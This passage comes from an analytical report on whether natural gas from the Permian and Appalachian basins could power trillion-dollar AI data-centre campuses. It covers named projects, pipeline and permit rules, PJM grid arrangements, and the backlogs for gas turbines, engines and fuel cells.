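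Gas production began growing again once the pipelines had spare capacity. US gross gas withdrawals set a monthly record in July, and EIA named the Permian as the main cause. EIA expects national oil output to rise from 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 to 14.3 million in 2027. If all of that increase came from Permian wells with the present gas-to-oil ratio, it would add about 2.5 Bcf/d of gas, enough to supply 17 GW of combined-cycle plants.

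An oil slump would do the opposite, and oil prices can reverse quickly. In early November, oil had its biggest weekly drop since 2022, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *MDN's Energy Stories of Interest* (2026). If companies did only half the drilling needed to keep output level, output would fall by roughly 17% in a year, based on the IEA's estimate of how fast shale output declines without investment. In the Permian, that would be a loss of 4 Bcf/d, slightly more than a 24 GW campus would burn.

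The campus might still get enough gas to keep running. Ageing oil wells produce more gas per barrel, which would reduce the fall in gas output, and the pipelines would have spare room. The campus operator would have to compete with exporters for the remaining gas and could outbid them, though at a price closer to the one on the coast. A 24 GW campus could operate on those terms. A 100 GW campus would already be taking most of the basin's gas, leaving few other buyers to outbid, so its operator would have to pay companies to drill for gas when oil alone didn't justify the wells. The Permian is poorly suited to this because each new well there adds only about a seventh as much gas as one in Appalachia.

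### The main proposals

Chevron's Project Kilby in Reeves County is a good test of whether growth in gas production could power large data-centre campuses, because the company already produces oil and gas nearby. In June 2026, Chevron signed a 20-year contract to supply a Microsoft data centre from a 2.67 GW gas plant, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Chevron to build gas-fired West Texas power plant, supply Microsoft*. *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plant will not initially connect to the grid. GE Vernova turbines will supply most of the power, with smaller units from Solar Turbines. At full output the plant would burn 0.4 to 0.6 Bcf/d, no more than 3% of Permian production.

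Kilby's fuel is nearby, but its planned start date slipped by about a year in seven months. In November 2025, Chevron planned to decide whether to invest early in 2026 and start operating in 2027, with capacity of up to 5 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025). In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Chevron had ordered seven turbines for a 2.5 GW plant that could start in late 2027 and later expand to 5 GW. By June, the company expected to decide by the end of 2026, according to World Oil's *Chevron signs 20-year Microsoft power deal for West Texas AI project*. Quartz (2026) gives late 2028 for first power and says development will continue through the 2030s. A trillion-dollar campus would need nine times as much power as Kilby would supply.

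Other developers have similar or larger plans. Liberty Energy, an oilfield-services company, and the developer PowerBridge plan a 2 GW campus. Pacifico Energy has proposed GW Ranch, a 5 GW off-grid campus in Pecos County, and Fermi America has proposed up to 11 GW near Amarillo from gas, nuclear and solar power. Together, Kilby, the Liberty campus and GW Ranch would have less than 10 GW, or about 40% of what one trillion-dollar campus would draw.

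Google announced a campus in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle, in November 2025. The county is well north of the Permian oil fields, so a gas plant there would depend on long-distance pipelines. A Kinder Morgan affiliate is already expanding one and plans to add 0.55 Bcf/d by the third quarter of 2028 to meet growing demand in the Panhandle, at a cost of about $200 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *KMI to acquire Monument natural gas system as first-quarter income jumps 36%*. That is enough gas for 3.7 GW of combined-cycle plants, and the expansion would cost a small fraction of what the plants would.

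### State rules for pipelines, permits and the grid

Texas makes it easy to build a pipeline that stays inside the state. The Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, requires an operating permit, but the builder does not have to show that the public needs the line, as it would before FERC. The owners of Blackcomb committed to the 365-mile pipeline in mid-2024 and expected to open it a little over two years later. Permian Link is only about 70 miles longer but will join an interstate system, and Kinder Morgan allows nearly four years for it. Federal review probably explains some of the difference, though equipment shortages also affect pipeline schedules.

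Air permits can be quick too, at least for small plants. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) offers power generators a standard permit with preset conditions, so applicants avoid a case-by-case review. But a plant that exceeds federal pollution thresholds can't use it, so a multi-gigawatt campus needs a full permit.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, sets conditions for new customers of 75 MW or more. They must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in Texas, and ERCOT can make them cut their demand in an emergency. The law also restricts netting, in which a data centre takes power from a neighbouring plant and the grid meter registers only the difference. If the plant already serves the grid, state regulators must approve the arrangement, because other customers could lose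 that supply. A campus that builds new generators for itself avoids this review.

By August 2026, ERCOT had an estimated 474 GW of connection requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), almost as much as the capacity of the entire US gas fleet. ERCOT was about to study a first group of projects together, a process it calls Batch Zero, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the queue and paused new data-centre connections. Developers who don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

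An off-grid campus might have ignored that order, but on 21 September Abbott also told TCEQ to stop approving environmental permits for data centres. The state applied this pause unevenly. Two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after it began (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ resumed normal reviews in mid-November (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

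Texas may soon pause permits again, because Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. ERCOT plans to publish its findings on 10 December, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The pause on environmental permits lasted about two months, which would hardly affect a project due in 2036, but a moratorium of a year or two would make the 2031 date much harder to meet. Opposition to data centres now comes from both parties, so developers can no longer count on the state's support, although Texas still has lighter rules for pipelines than most places.

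### Cold, water and workers

In freezing weather, water in raw gas turns to ice and blocks wellheads and gathering lines, an event the industry calls a freeze-off. Winter storm Fern cut gas supply in January 2026 just as heating demand rose, and the Henry Hub price averaged $7.72 for the month. A much worse storm in February 2021 cut Texas gas output by almost half. An off-grid campus would be especially exposed, since it would have no other source of electricity if it lost its fuel during a statewide gas shortage.

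A campus could protect itself during a storm with stored gas, generators that also burn oil, or a grid connection. To replace half its fuel for five days, a 24 GW campus with combined-cycle plants would need about 9 Bcf in storage, and a 100 GW campus would need 37 Bcf. The country holds more than 3,600 Bcf in storage, but the campus would need its share close by, with a pipeline able to deliver it during the storm. The campus could also stop training for a few days at a cost, but stopping computers that serve customers would be harder to accept.

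Water affects the choice of generator. A combined-cycle plant with conventional wet cooling evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so 24 GW would use about 115 million gallons a day, as much as a large city. Developers can cool the steam with air instead, which uses almost no water but makes the plant less efficient and more expensive. Simple-cycle turbines and piston engines need little water but burn more gas, which may be a reasonable trade-off in a dry region with plenty of gas.

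The region is also thinly populated. Reeves County had fewer than 15,000 residents at the 2020 census, so builders of a large campus would have to bring in and house most of their workers. High oil prices make this harder, because oil companies hire from the same pool of electricians, welders and truck drivers. The two industries also compete for machines, and campus builders may have to wait for the same kinds of equipment as the companies building pipelines to carry gas out of the basin. Kinder Morgan's managers acknowledged in mid-2026 that growing demand for turbines and compressors was putting pressure on construction schedules, RBN Energy reported.

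## Regional data: Appalachia

The Marcellus and Utica shales under Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Ohio produce about 36 Bcf/d, just over a third of lower-48 output. Companies drill there for gas, and very little oil comes with it. They can stop drilling or hold wells back when the gas price falls too low, so Appalachia has had nothing like the months of negative prices at Waha. A campus owner could also pay for new wells through a long contract, and that supply would not depend on the oil price.

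But Appalachian output has hardly grown since the boom of the 2010s. It stayed between 34 and 36 Bcf/d through the first half of this decade, according to RBN Energy's *Don't Stop Believin'* (2025). Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA August STEO* (2026) notes that national output is now setting records with little growth from the region. EIA's regional figures do imply a rise of about 1 Bcf/d in 2025, or roughly 3%.

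### Why output has stayed flat

The usual explanation is a lack of pipeline capacity to carry gas out of the region. RBN Energy reports that pipeline building in the Northeast had nearly stopped by 2020, mostly because of regulatory and legal setbacks, while gas demand inside the region grew more slowly. The trapped gas held down local prices, which gave companies less reason to drill.

Prices fit this account. Gas at Eastern Gas South, the main trading hub in southwest Pennsylvania, has usually sold for 50 cents to a dollar less per million Btu than at Henry Hub. But some of that gap is the cost of moving gas to the Gulf Coast and would remain even if the pipelines had spare capacity.

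The Haynesville is a better test because it sells into the same national market but lies close to the export terminals. When prices recovered, its output grew faster than Appalachia's even though its wells cost more to drill, which suggests that a shortage of pipeline capacity was limiting Appalachia's growth.

The Mountain Valley Pipeline opened in June 2024 with capacity for 2 Bcf/d, but Appalachian output rose by only about half that much in 2025. The pipeline ends in southern Virginia, where it joins Transco, a large interstate system. RBN Energy lists several expansions on or near Transco that were still to come, so Mountain Valley may have moved part of the bottleneck further south.

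Drilling data are harder to interpret. Over the past year, roughly a quarter of the wells that companies completed came from the region's shrinking stock of drilled but uncompleted wells. Companies may have done this because they expected no new pipeline space or because they thought gas was too cheap to justify more rigs. Either way, the region now has less gas that it could quickly bring into production. At the average initial output for an Appalachian well, the about 230 wells taken from this stock would together have started at about 3.2 Bcf/d, nearly enough to power a trillion-dollar campus at present costs.

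### The claim that output could double

Large Marcellus producers say they could double their output if they found buyers, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. They have an interest in saying so, since the claim attracts customers and investors.

Producers forecast much more modest growth. EQT, the largest Marcellus producer, expects Appalachian output to grow by under 3% a year, reaching 42 to 43 Bcf/d in about 2031, with new power plants inside the region accounting for most of the increase. This is compatible with the higher figure for what producers could supply, because the forecast reflects what they think customers will buy. Even so, EQT's view of demand is on the high side. It has estimated that data centres could need up to 10 Bcf/d by 2030, three times the Goldman Sachs figure that the Center on Global Energy Policy cites alongside it.

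The claim does not include the gas price needed for doubling. According to Citrini, EQT was one of the three producers that wanted $5 per million Btu before expanding much, and EIA expects Henry Hub to average $2.88 in 2027. Doubling would therefore probably require contracts priced well above the current market.

The drilling looks feasible. Appalachian companies now complete about 830 wells a year to keep output flat. If output rose steadily to 72 Bcf/d over ten years, they would need about 1,900 wells in the final year, most of them to replace declining ones. That would take around 85 rigs, close to the 80 or so in the Marcellus in 2019. The actual requirement would be somewhat higher, because wells in a fast-growing region are younger and decline faster.

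It is less certain whether enough good drilling sites remain. A ten-year doubling would extract about 200 Tcf, more than the current proved reserves of Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Ohio. Boswell and colleagues found no sign that Marcellus wells were getting worse, and the Potential Gas Committee's estimate for its Atlantic area would cover the doubled rate for decades. The industry is confident that the Marcellus has ample reserves for decades, but Blum says this holds only as long as companies don't overproduce. Doubling output would use up the best sites twice as fast.

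A campus on the gas field would avoid the region's main obstacle because producers could supply it through pipelines within one state, without waiting for a new interstate line. Blum reports that Range Resources sends about half of its Pennsylvania gas towards the Gulf Coast, but that almost all of its further growth will come from nearby data centres because of pipeline limits.

The advantage shrinks as the campus grows. A 24 GW campus with combined-cycle plants would need 3.6 Bcf/d, a tenth of the region's output, and that gas would have to come from wells across a wide area. Southwest Pennsylvania borders West Virginia and Ohio, so some of the pipelines might well cross a state line and need federal approval.

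### Homer City

Homer City, about 50 miles east of Pittsburgh, had Pennsylvania's largest coal-fired power station until 2023. In April 2025 the site's owners announced a 4.5 GW gas plant there to supply data centres and hoped to start it in 2027. They now expect first power in early 2028, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026).

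WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) reports that GE Vernova is supplying seven large 7HA.02 turbines for the $10 billion Homer City plant, and that two were in place by mid-November 2026. The contractor, Kiewit, had been building for a year and had more than 2,000 workers on site, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026).

Pennsylvania approved the plant's air permit in November 2025, only seven months after the announcement. Opponents have challenged the permit, and the case was still open a year later, according to *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), a fact sheet from Concerned Residents of Western PA, which opposes the project. The state also has to decide on a change to the wastewater permit. Construction has continued, so the owners would bear the cost if they lost.

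They are also seeking a federal loan guarantee, which would make borrowing cheaper. The Department of Energy has finished its environmental review of the application and extended it to cover a new six-mile gas pipeline.

The plant's owners have pledged to buy $15 billion of gas from EQT, which will also build the supporting pipelines, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Full Speed Ahead for Largest U.S. Gas-Fired Plant, Coming in SWPA*. At $3 per million Btu, $15 billion would buy enough gas to run the plant at full output for about 18 years. An earlier report, OK Energy Today's *Texas Eastern to provide gas for largest gas-fired power plant in US* (2025), named Texas Eastern, an existing interstate pipeline, as the source. Both reports could be right if EQT's new lines connect to Texas Eastern.

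Homer City would burn 0.75 Bcf/d, or 2% of the region's output. According to the opponents' fact sheet, this would take 250 new wells every five years. At the region's present ratio of new wells to output, about 85 would be enough over the same period.

The coal plant left power lines to both PJM's grid and New York's, which gives the campus a possible source of backup power and a way to sell any surplus. But the coal plant produced only 1.9 GW, so the old lines may not be able to carry the new plant's full output.

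The owners of the Homer City gas plant began building before they had a publicly confirmed tenant. Amazon confirmed its interest in August 2026 and then filed a preliminary plan for 36 data centres on about 1,100 acres, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Amazon Files Plans for 36 Data Centers at Homer City Gas Plant* (2026). The county's review should end on 12 January 2027. If Amazon withdrew, the plant would need another customer or a much larger grid connection.

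### The plants near Portsmouth

The Ohio project has a tenant, but construction of its main power supply has not started. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, plans 9.2 GW of gas plants for the Pike County campus, on and around a former uranium-enrichment site north of Portsmouth. Japan has agreed to provide $33.3 billion for the plants under a trade deal with the United States, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The Energy Mag's *SoftBank, DOE Back 10GW Ohio AI Data Center and Power Buildout* (2026) reports that SB Energy intends to spread the generators across several sites.

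To reassure lenders, Nvidia has guaranteed part of the value of the land, power supply and buildings for the first 4.25 GW of the 8 GW that OpenAI is leasing. It could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to pay, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The local terms are not final. In November Pike County (2026) asked for public comment on a proposal for up to 17 buildings, under which the company would pay $1.5 billion over time in exchange for property-tax exemptions.

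SB Energy says it has reserved delivery slots for turbines, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*. Reservations are weaker evidence than turbines on their foundations, particularly for a project twice the size of Homer City. In March 2026 the energy analyst Dennis Wamsted doubted that anyone would build it at full size, because manufacturers had sold nearly all their turbines through 2029 or 2030, according to Kowalski's *Trump deal for a $33B gas megaplant in Ohio faces huge hurdles*. SB Energy has since signed a tenant and applied for its first plant, so the project is firmer than it was then.

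Ohio regulators are considering a first plant of 1.7 GW, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the total. Under SB Energy's August schedule, construction would start in early 2027 and the first units would run from the third quarter of 2028. The plant would combine simple-cycle and combined-cycle turbines, which could let the simple-cycle units start first.

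Federal agencies are moving quickly. Their environmental review began on 10 July 2026 and should end on 23 December, and they chose the lighter of two available procedures, according to Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News. In July, however, Ohio's environmental regulator found an application for a water-quality certificate incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species.

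The first 800 MW of the campus can run largely on the existing grid. Later phases need $4.2 billion of new transmission, including about 50 miles of 765-kilovolt line, the highest voltage in use in the United States. SB Energy has agreed to pay for the lines, but the main one still needs state approval.

Gas may be harder to deliver here than at Homer City. Jimmy Stewart, president of the Ohio Gas Association, estimated that the plants would burn about a fifth of Ohio's production. He thought the state could spare it because it already exports much of its gas, but Marcellus Drilling News reports that a more recent study of Ohio's shale raised the possibility that the state could run short of its own gas. Most of Ohio's shale wells are also in the east, while Pike County is in the south. The Department of Energy says the project includes a new interstate pipeline but doesn't name a gas supplier.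 The campus would therefore face a federal approval process that a site on the gas field can avoid.

In March, Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) reported that SoftBank planned to install all of the Ohio campus's gas-fired power by the end of the decade. By August, OpenAI's construction schedule for the campus ran to 2032, two years after Aschenbrenner's date for a 100 GW cluster.

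### PJM's rules for campuses with their own plants

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in Pennsylvania, Ohio, West Virginia and all or part of ten other states. Its rules apply only if a campus or its power plant connects to that grid. An off-grid campus still needs state permits.

Ohio has approved several plants of this kind, including a 200 MW plant for a data centre in New Albany (Ohio Power Siting Board, *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*, 2025) and a 350 MW plant with batteries for another in Wood County (Ohio Power Siting Board, *OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant*, 2026). An 800 MW plant in Fayette County will supply nearby factories (Scioto Post, *OPSB Approves Fayette County Power Plant, Youngstown Transmission Line*, 2026). A trillion-dollar campus would draw 30 times the output of the largest of these plants.

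Campuses that want both their own plant and a grid connection have had a harder time. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let an Amazon data centre take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Utilities had objected that such a customer would rely on the grid for backup without paying its share. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules for these arrangements unfair and unclear, and it ordered PJM to offer three new types of service:

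- Under firm contract demand, the campus reserves a fixed amount of grid power and relies on its own plant for the rest.
- Under non-firm contract demand, PJM can cut off the grid supply when the system is short.
- Interim non-firm service lets a campus draw grid power when there is some to spare, until the upgrades for a firm supply are ready.

The non-firm options suit a campus that needs the grid only to cover ordinary repairs. They would protect it poorly in a severe cold spell, when its gas supply and PJM's other generators could fail together. A campus that wanted secure backup for all 24 GW would have to reserve that much firm power, and PJM would have to find the plants and lines to provide it.

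A new plant that sells to the grid must join a queue for review. Kowalski reported that in 2026 PJM was only starting to review applications filed since 2022. Competitive Power Ventures, a developer, expects to finish a 1.45 GW grid-connected plant in Ohio in late 2031, more than five years after it began the approval process.

The Portsmouth project is taking a faster route to a grid connection through PJM's "state agreement approach", in which a state asks PJM to plan power lines for a particular purpose and takes responsibility for their cost. New Jersey first used it for offshore wind. In October 2026 PJM filed with FERC a signed agreement to study Ohio's request, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026). Howland (2026) reports in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* that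 the project includes roughly 10 GW of data-centre demand and 10.2 GW of gas plants. The agreement does not give the project permission to connect, and few projects will have a state government willing to make such a request.

### Pipelines to the Southeast and the Gulf

Campus owners will have to compete for Appalachian gas with customers further south as new pipelines open. Utilities there are replacing coal plants with gas, and EQT has signed ten-year contracts to supply Duke Energy and Southern Company with 1.2 Bcf/d from 2027.

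| Project | Capacity (Bcf/d) | Route |
|---|---:|---|
| Southeast Supply Enhancement | 1.6 | Along Transco, from Virginia into the Southeast |
| Borealis | up to 2 | From Ohio towards the Gulf Coast |
| Kosciusko Junction | 1.16, expandable to 1.58 | From Mississippi to power plants in the Southeast |
| Mississippi Crossing and South System Expansion 4 | over 3.4 | From Mississippi into the Southeast |

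The capacities come from Pipeline & Gas Journal's *FERC Issues Environmental Assessment for Transco's Southeast Supply Enhancement Project*, RBN Energy, Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Issues DEIS for Boardwalk Pipe to Carry M-U Gas to Southeast*, and Pipeline & Gas Journal's *FERC Clears Draft EIS for Nearly 500 Miles*.

Adding these figures together would overstate how much more gas can leave Appalachia. Only Borealis starts in the producing region. The Transco expansion moves gas that has already reached Virginia, and the Mississippi projects can also carry gas from the Haynesville and other fields. Borealis and the Transco expansion have a combined capacity of 3.6 Bcf/d, as much as one trillion-dollar campus would burn in combined-cycle plants.

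New pipelines would help a campus by encouraging drilling, but they would also let producers sell elsewhere, which should raise the local price. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that easier pipeline permits could undermine the case for building data centres beside gas that can't easily reach other markets.

### The share a campus would take

The table compares the fuel each campus would need at full power with the region's current 36 Bcf/d and with 42.5 Bcf/d, the middle of EQT's forecast range.

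| Campus and generators | Gas (Bcf/d) | Share of output now | Share of EQT's forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 GW of computers, combined cycle | 3.6 | 10% | 8% |
| 20 GW of computers, engines | 4.8 | 13% | 11% |
| 20 GW of computers, simple cycle | 5.6 | 16% | 13% |
| 100 GW total, combined cycle | 14.8 | 41% | 35% |
| 100 GW total, engines | 19.9 | 55% | 47% |
| 100 GW total, simple cycle | 23.2 | 64% | 55% |

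The growth EQT expects could supply one campus built at present costs, with any of these generators, if that campus got most of the new gas. Three such campuses would need at least 10.7 Bcf/d, well above the forecast. If producers doubled output, the extra 36 Bcf/d could run all three, or two 100 GW campuses with combined-cycle plants.

### Appalachia and West Texas compared

Gas has recently been much cheaper in West Texas than in Appalachia, but new pipelines should remove most of the West Texas surplus. Appalachia's discount is smaller and has lasted longer. Any difference in fuel bills would be small compared with the cost of the campus, so price is a weak reason to choose either region.

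Appalachia has the more dependable gas supply over the long term, since a drop in the oil price wouldn't stop drilling there. Cold weather can still cut production. Federal investigators found that output fell by 23% in the Marcellus and 54% in the Utica during winter storm Elliott in December 2022. An off-grid campus would need stored gas or another backup in either region, though Appalachia has many old gas fields that companies already use for storage.

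Water is also easier to find in Appalachia than in the Permian. Homer City's cooling system could take up to 34 million gallons a day from a nearby creek and lose 27 million to evaporation, according to Concerned Residents of Western PA. A 24 GW campus with the same design would lose over 140 million gallons a day. That would strain a small river, but supplying it in the Permian would be far harder.

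Texas still has the simpler pipeline rules, which are more useful there because pipelines can run long distances without leaving the state. Its advantage in other permits is less clear since it paused data-centre approvals. Pennsylvania approved Homer City's air permit quickly, but an aide to Governor Josh Shapiro said in August that only two of about 100 proposed data centres in the state had all their permits, Marcellus Drilling News reported. Environmental groups there also want to ban gas power at data centres.

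Appalachia is ahead in building very large gas plants. Homer City already has turbines in place, whereas Chevron had not made its final decision on Kilby when it signed with Microsoft in June. Homer City and the Portsmouth plants would provide 13.7 GW, and NextEra has a final agreement for another 4.3 GW in southwest Pennsylvania. The combined 18 GW is three-quarters of what one trillion-dollar campus would draw, but it is divided among several sites and at least two tenants.

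## Order books and project counts: how fast gas plants can be built

A developer who wanted to build a plant like Homer City today would wait years for the turbines. GE Vernova, which is supplying that plant, expects that by the end of this year it will have sold most of its output through 2030. Aschenbrenner's two-year figure for building a combined-cycle plant covers only construction, and a new customer would now wait longer than that for turbines.

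### Why large turbines are scarce

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power make most of the world's large gas turbines. The turbines need blades and vanes that survive extreme heat, and four firms dominate Western production of these parts: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. Pandey and colleagues explain that the blades are single crystals of nickel alloy with small amounts of rare metals such as rhenium and yttrium. China restricts exports of yttrium. The four firms also supply makers of civilian and military jet engines, so power companies compete with airlines and air forces for castings.

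Past slumps have made the industry wary of building new factories. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, when deregulation and the dot-com boom had raised hopes for electricity demand. Orders then fell sharply, and the company averaged about 20 GW a year between 2006 and 2016. In the next slump, from 2017 to 2022, both GE and Siemens fell below 10 GW a year. That slump overlapped with the pandemic, when aircraft orders also dropped, so the casting firms lost business from turbine and aircraft makers at the same time. These firms are far smaller than the companies they supply and would suffer most if they expanded for an AI boom that ended early.

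In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues found that most manufacturers were responding cautiously to data-centre demand. GE Vernova was then planning to reach 24 GW a year, roughly its output before the last slump. It has since added a target of 30 GW for 2030, half of what it shipped in 2001.

### The turbine makers' order books

In July 2026 GE Vernova (2026) had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract, up from 100 GW three months earlier. Firm orders made up 53 GW, and the other 63 GW were slot reservations, for which customers make a down payment to hold a place in the production schedule. Some agreements run into 2031, and the company expects to have sold more than half of that year's output by the end of 2026.

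GE Vernova says its factories now produce at a rate of 20 GW a year, and it plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will build about 113 GW from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, almost exactly what it had sold by July. It plans to raise output within its existing factories, where it had installed more than 280 new machines by April (GE Vernova, 2026).

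Deliveries are still below these targets. The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter, an annual rate of 12 GW. In January, GE Vernova (2026) had assumed shipments in the high teens of gigawatts for 2026, so shipments would have to be much higher in the second half of the year to reach that level. Shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so one weak quarter doesn't show that the target is out of reach.

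Demand has not weakened since. In the third quarter, GE Vernova took $29.3 billion of orders across all its businesses, 96% more than a year earlier on a like-for-like basis, and its total backlog grew by $20 billion, according to the German report *GE Vernova* (2026).

Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 GW at the end of June. New customers face a wait of three years or more. The company shipped 6 GW in the quarter, equivalent to 24 GW a year, and Pandey and colleagues say it plans to exceed 30 GW a year by 2028–30. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together signed contracts for 35 GW that quarter and shipped 9 GW.

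Mitsubishi's plans are less clear. It told investors it would raise output of gas turbines and combined-cycle equipment by 30%. Bloomberg reported a plan to double capacity by 2027, but Pandey and colleagues could not find that plan in the company's earnings calls. Until recently Mitsubishi sold far fewer turbines than its two rivals and largely avoided the booms and slumps they went through, which may explain why it is more willing to expand.

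High demand has also attracted other suppliers. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). The Korean company Doosan Enerbility has begun making a large modern turbine of its own and has sold 1.9 GW of these turbines for xAI's data centres. That is a big order for a newcomer, but GE Vernova makes that much capacity in about five weeks at its present rate.

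Some turbine orders are speculative. Holbrook and colleagues report that some buyers have ordered turbines, mainly from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, and paid deposits without having a data-centre site. A resale market has developed for these orders and for others left over from failed projects. One buyer paid 16% above the original price for a delivery slot. A campus owner with enough money can therefore skip part of the queue, but only by taking a turbine that someone else would have used.

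### Faster machines that burn more gas

Developers can avoid the longest waits by choosing smaller machines. The table uses the heat rates from the fuel calculations above. The waits come from Pandey and colleagues, except the one for large turbines, which is Siemens Energy's figure from August.

| Plant | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Wait for delivery | Installation |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle | 6,400 | 3 years or more | 24–30 months |
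| Piston engines | 8,600 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months |
| Aeroderivative turbines | about 10,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |

A combined-cycle plant ordered now from Siemens Energy would start running at the end of 2031 at the earliest, and one using a 2031 slot at GE Vernova would start in about 2033. Engines ordered now could be running in 2028 or 2029. A campus that must reach full power by 2031 therefore needs turbines that someone has already reserved, or smaller machines that burn more gas for the same amount of electricity.

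Engines are easier to make in large numbers than turbines because they run much cooler, so most parts can be ordinary iron, steel or aluminium and only the hottest need special alloys. Many more companies also make them. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 suppliers, across all generator types, with off-grid data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier, and say engine makers have gained most. Utilities buy few engines, so data centres face less competition for them.

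INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines at the Shackelford County campus, could build 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025 and expects to nearly triple that by 2030, to about 10 GW. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. In December 2025, Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship and power-plant engines, was planning only small expansions, but by September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues listed it among the companies expanding more aggressively than the big turbine makers.

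Aeroderivative turbines are quick to install, but they need the same kind of blades as jet engines and large turbines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter and shipped 16. ProEnergy avoids part of the problem by rebuilding engine cores from old Boeing 747s. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, plans to make 0.2 GW of turbines in 2027, 1 GW in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029. The engine they are based on was still being tested at the end of 2025.

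Fuel cells are as efficient as combined-cycle plants and can be installed in weeks. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders, 3.8 GW by SemiAnalysis's count, and said it could make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, the largest fuel-cell plants of this type produced only tens of megawatts. The stacks that generate the electricity wear out after five or six years. If replacing a stack takes as much factory capacity as making a new one, replacements would take up a company's entire output of 2 GW a year once its fleet reached 10 to 12 GW.

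A gas-fired boiler with a steam turbine needs no gas turbine. The technology is old and reliable, and it converts about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so it uses roughly as much gas as a simple-cycle turbine. But building the boilers requires the same scarce boilermakers as combined-cycle plants, and steam plants face the stricter federal pollution threshold of 100 tons a year. Boilers are therefore a poor way to save time unless a developer can reuse equipment at an old power station.

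### What developers have announced, ordered and started

Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* reports that Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks energy projects, counted 378 GW of US gas-fired capacity in development in August 2026, up from 252 GW in January. Half of the August total, 189 GW, would directly power data centres. Texas has 122 GW, including 77 GW for data centres, though the group counted these projects before the state paused approvals.

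Only 52 GW is under construction across the country, of which 16.9 GW is for data centres. That is 9% of the capacity planned for data centres, compared with 19% for other gas plants. Much of the difference must be because developers announced many of the data-centre plants only this year. But the data-centre plants, which make up half the planned total, are also less certain to be built.

SemiAnalysis counts equipment orders instead of projects. In September, Holbrook and colleagues put firm orders for behind-the-meter AI power at 75 GW, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter. They count an order only if it is binding, the manufacturer has received it, and they can link it to a project. SemiAnalysis sells this data, and outsiders can't check the individual orders.

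It is quite possible for 75 GW to be on order when only 16.9 GW is under construction, because orders can come several years before construction starts. SemiAnalysis counts a plant once someone has ordered its machines, while Global Energy Monitor counts it from the day a developer announces it. The two also cover different plants. A gas plant that serves a data centre through the grid can appear in Global Energy Monitor's count but not in SemiAnalysis's, which may include some machines bound for other countries.

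GE Vernova's order book gives a rough check on SemiAnalysis's 75 GW total. The company says 20% of its contracts explicitly support data centres, which is about 23 GW worldwide, including reservations. The rest would have to come from Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi and the many makers of engines, small turbines and fuel cells. That is plausible because many suppliers now have large orders, but the total then depends heavily on companies that have never delivered on this scale.

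Many announced plants will never be built. Developers have withdrawn most of the generating capacity they have applied to connect to US grids since 2000, and announcing a gas plant, or even getting a permit for one, costs little. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its air permit in under four weeks for a $900 fee. They therefore treat a permit as weak evidence that a plant will be built, and look for a tenant, finance, a firm gas contract and purchased equipment.

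If every firm order led to a working plant and no other project went ahead, developers would complete about 40% of the data-centre capacity in Global Energy Monitor's count. That completion rate would be high by past standards. Some firm orders will fail, but the machines are valuable enough that another data centre will probably use them.

### Transformers, switchgear and workers

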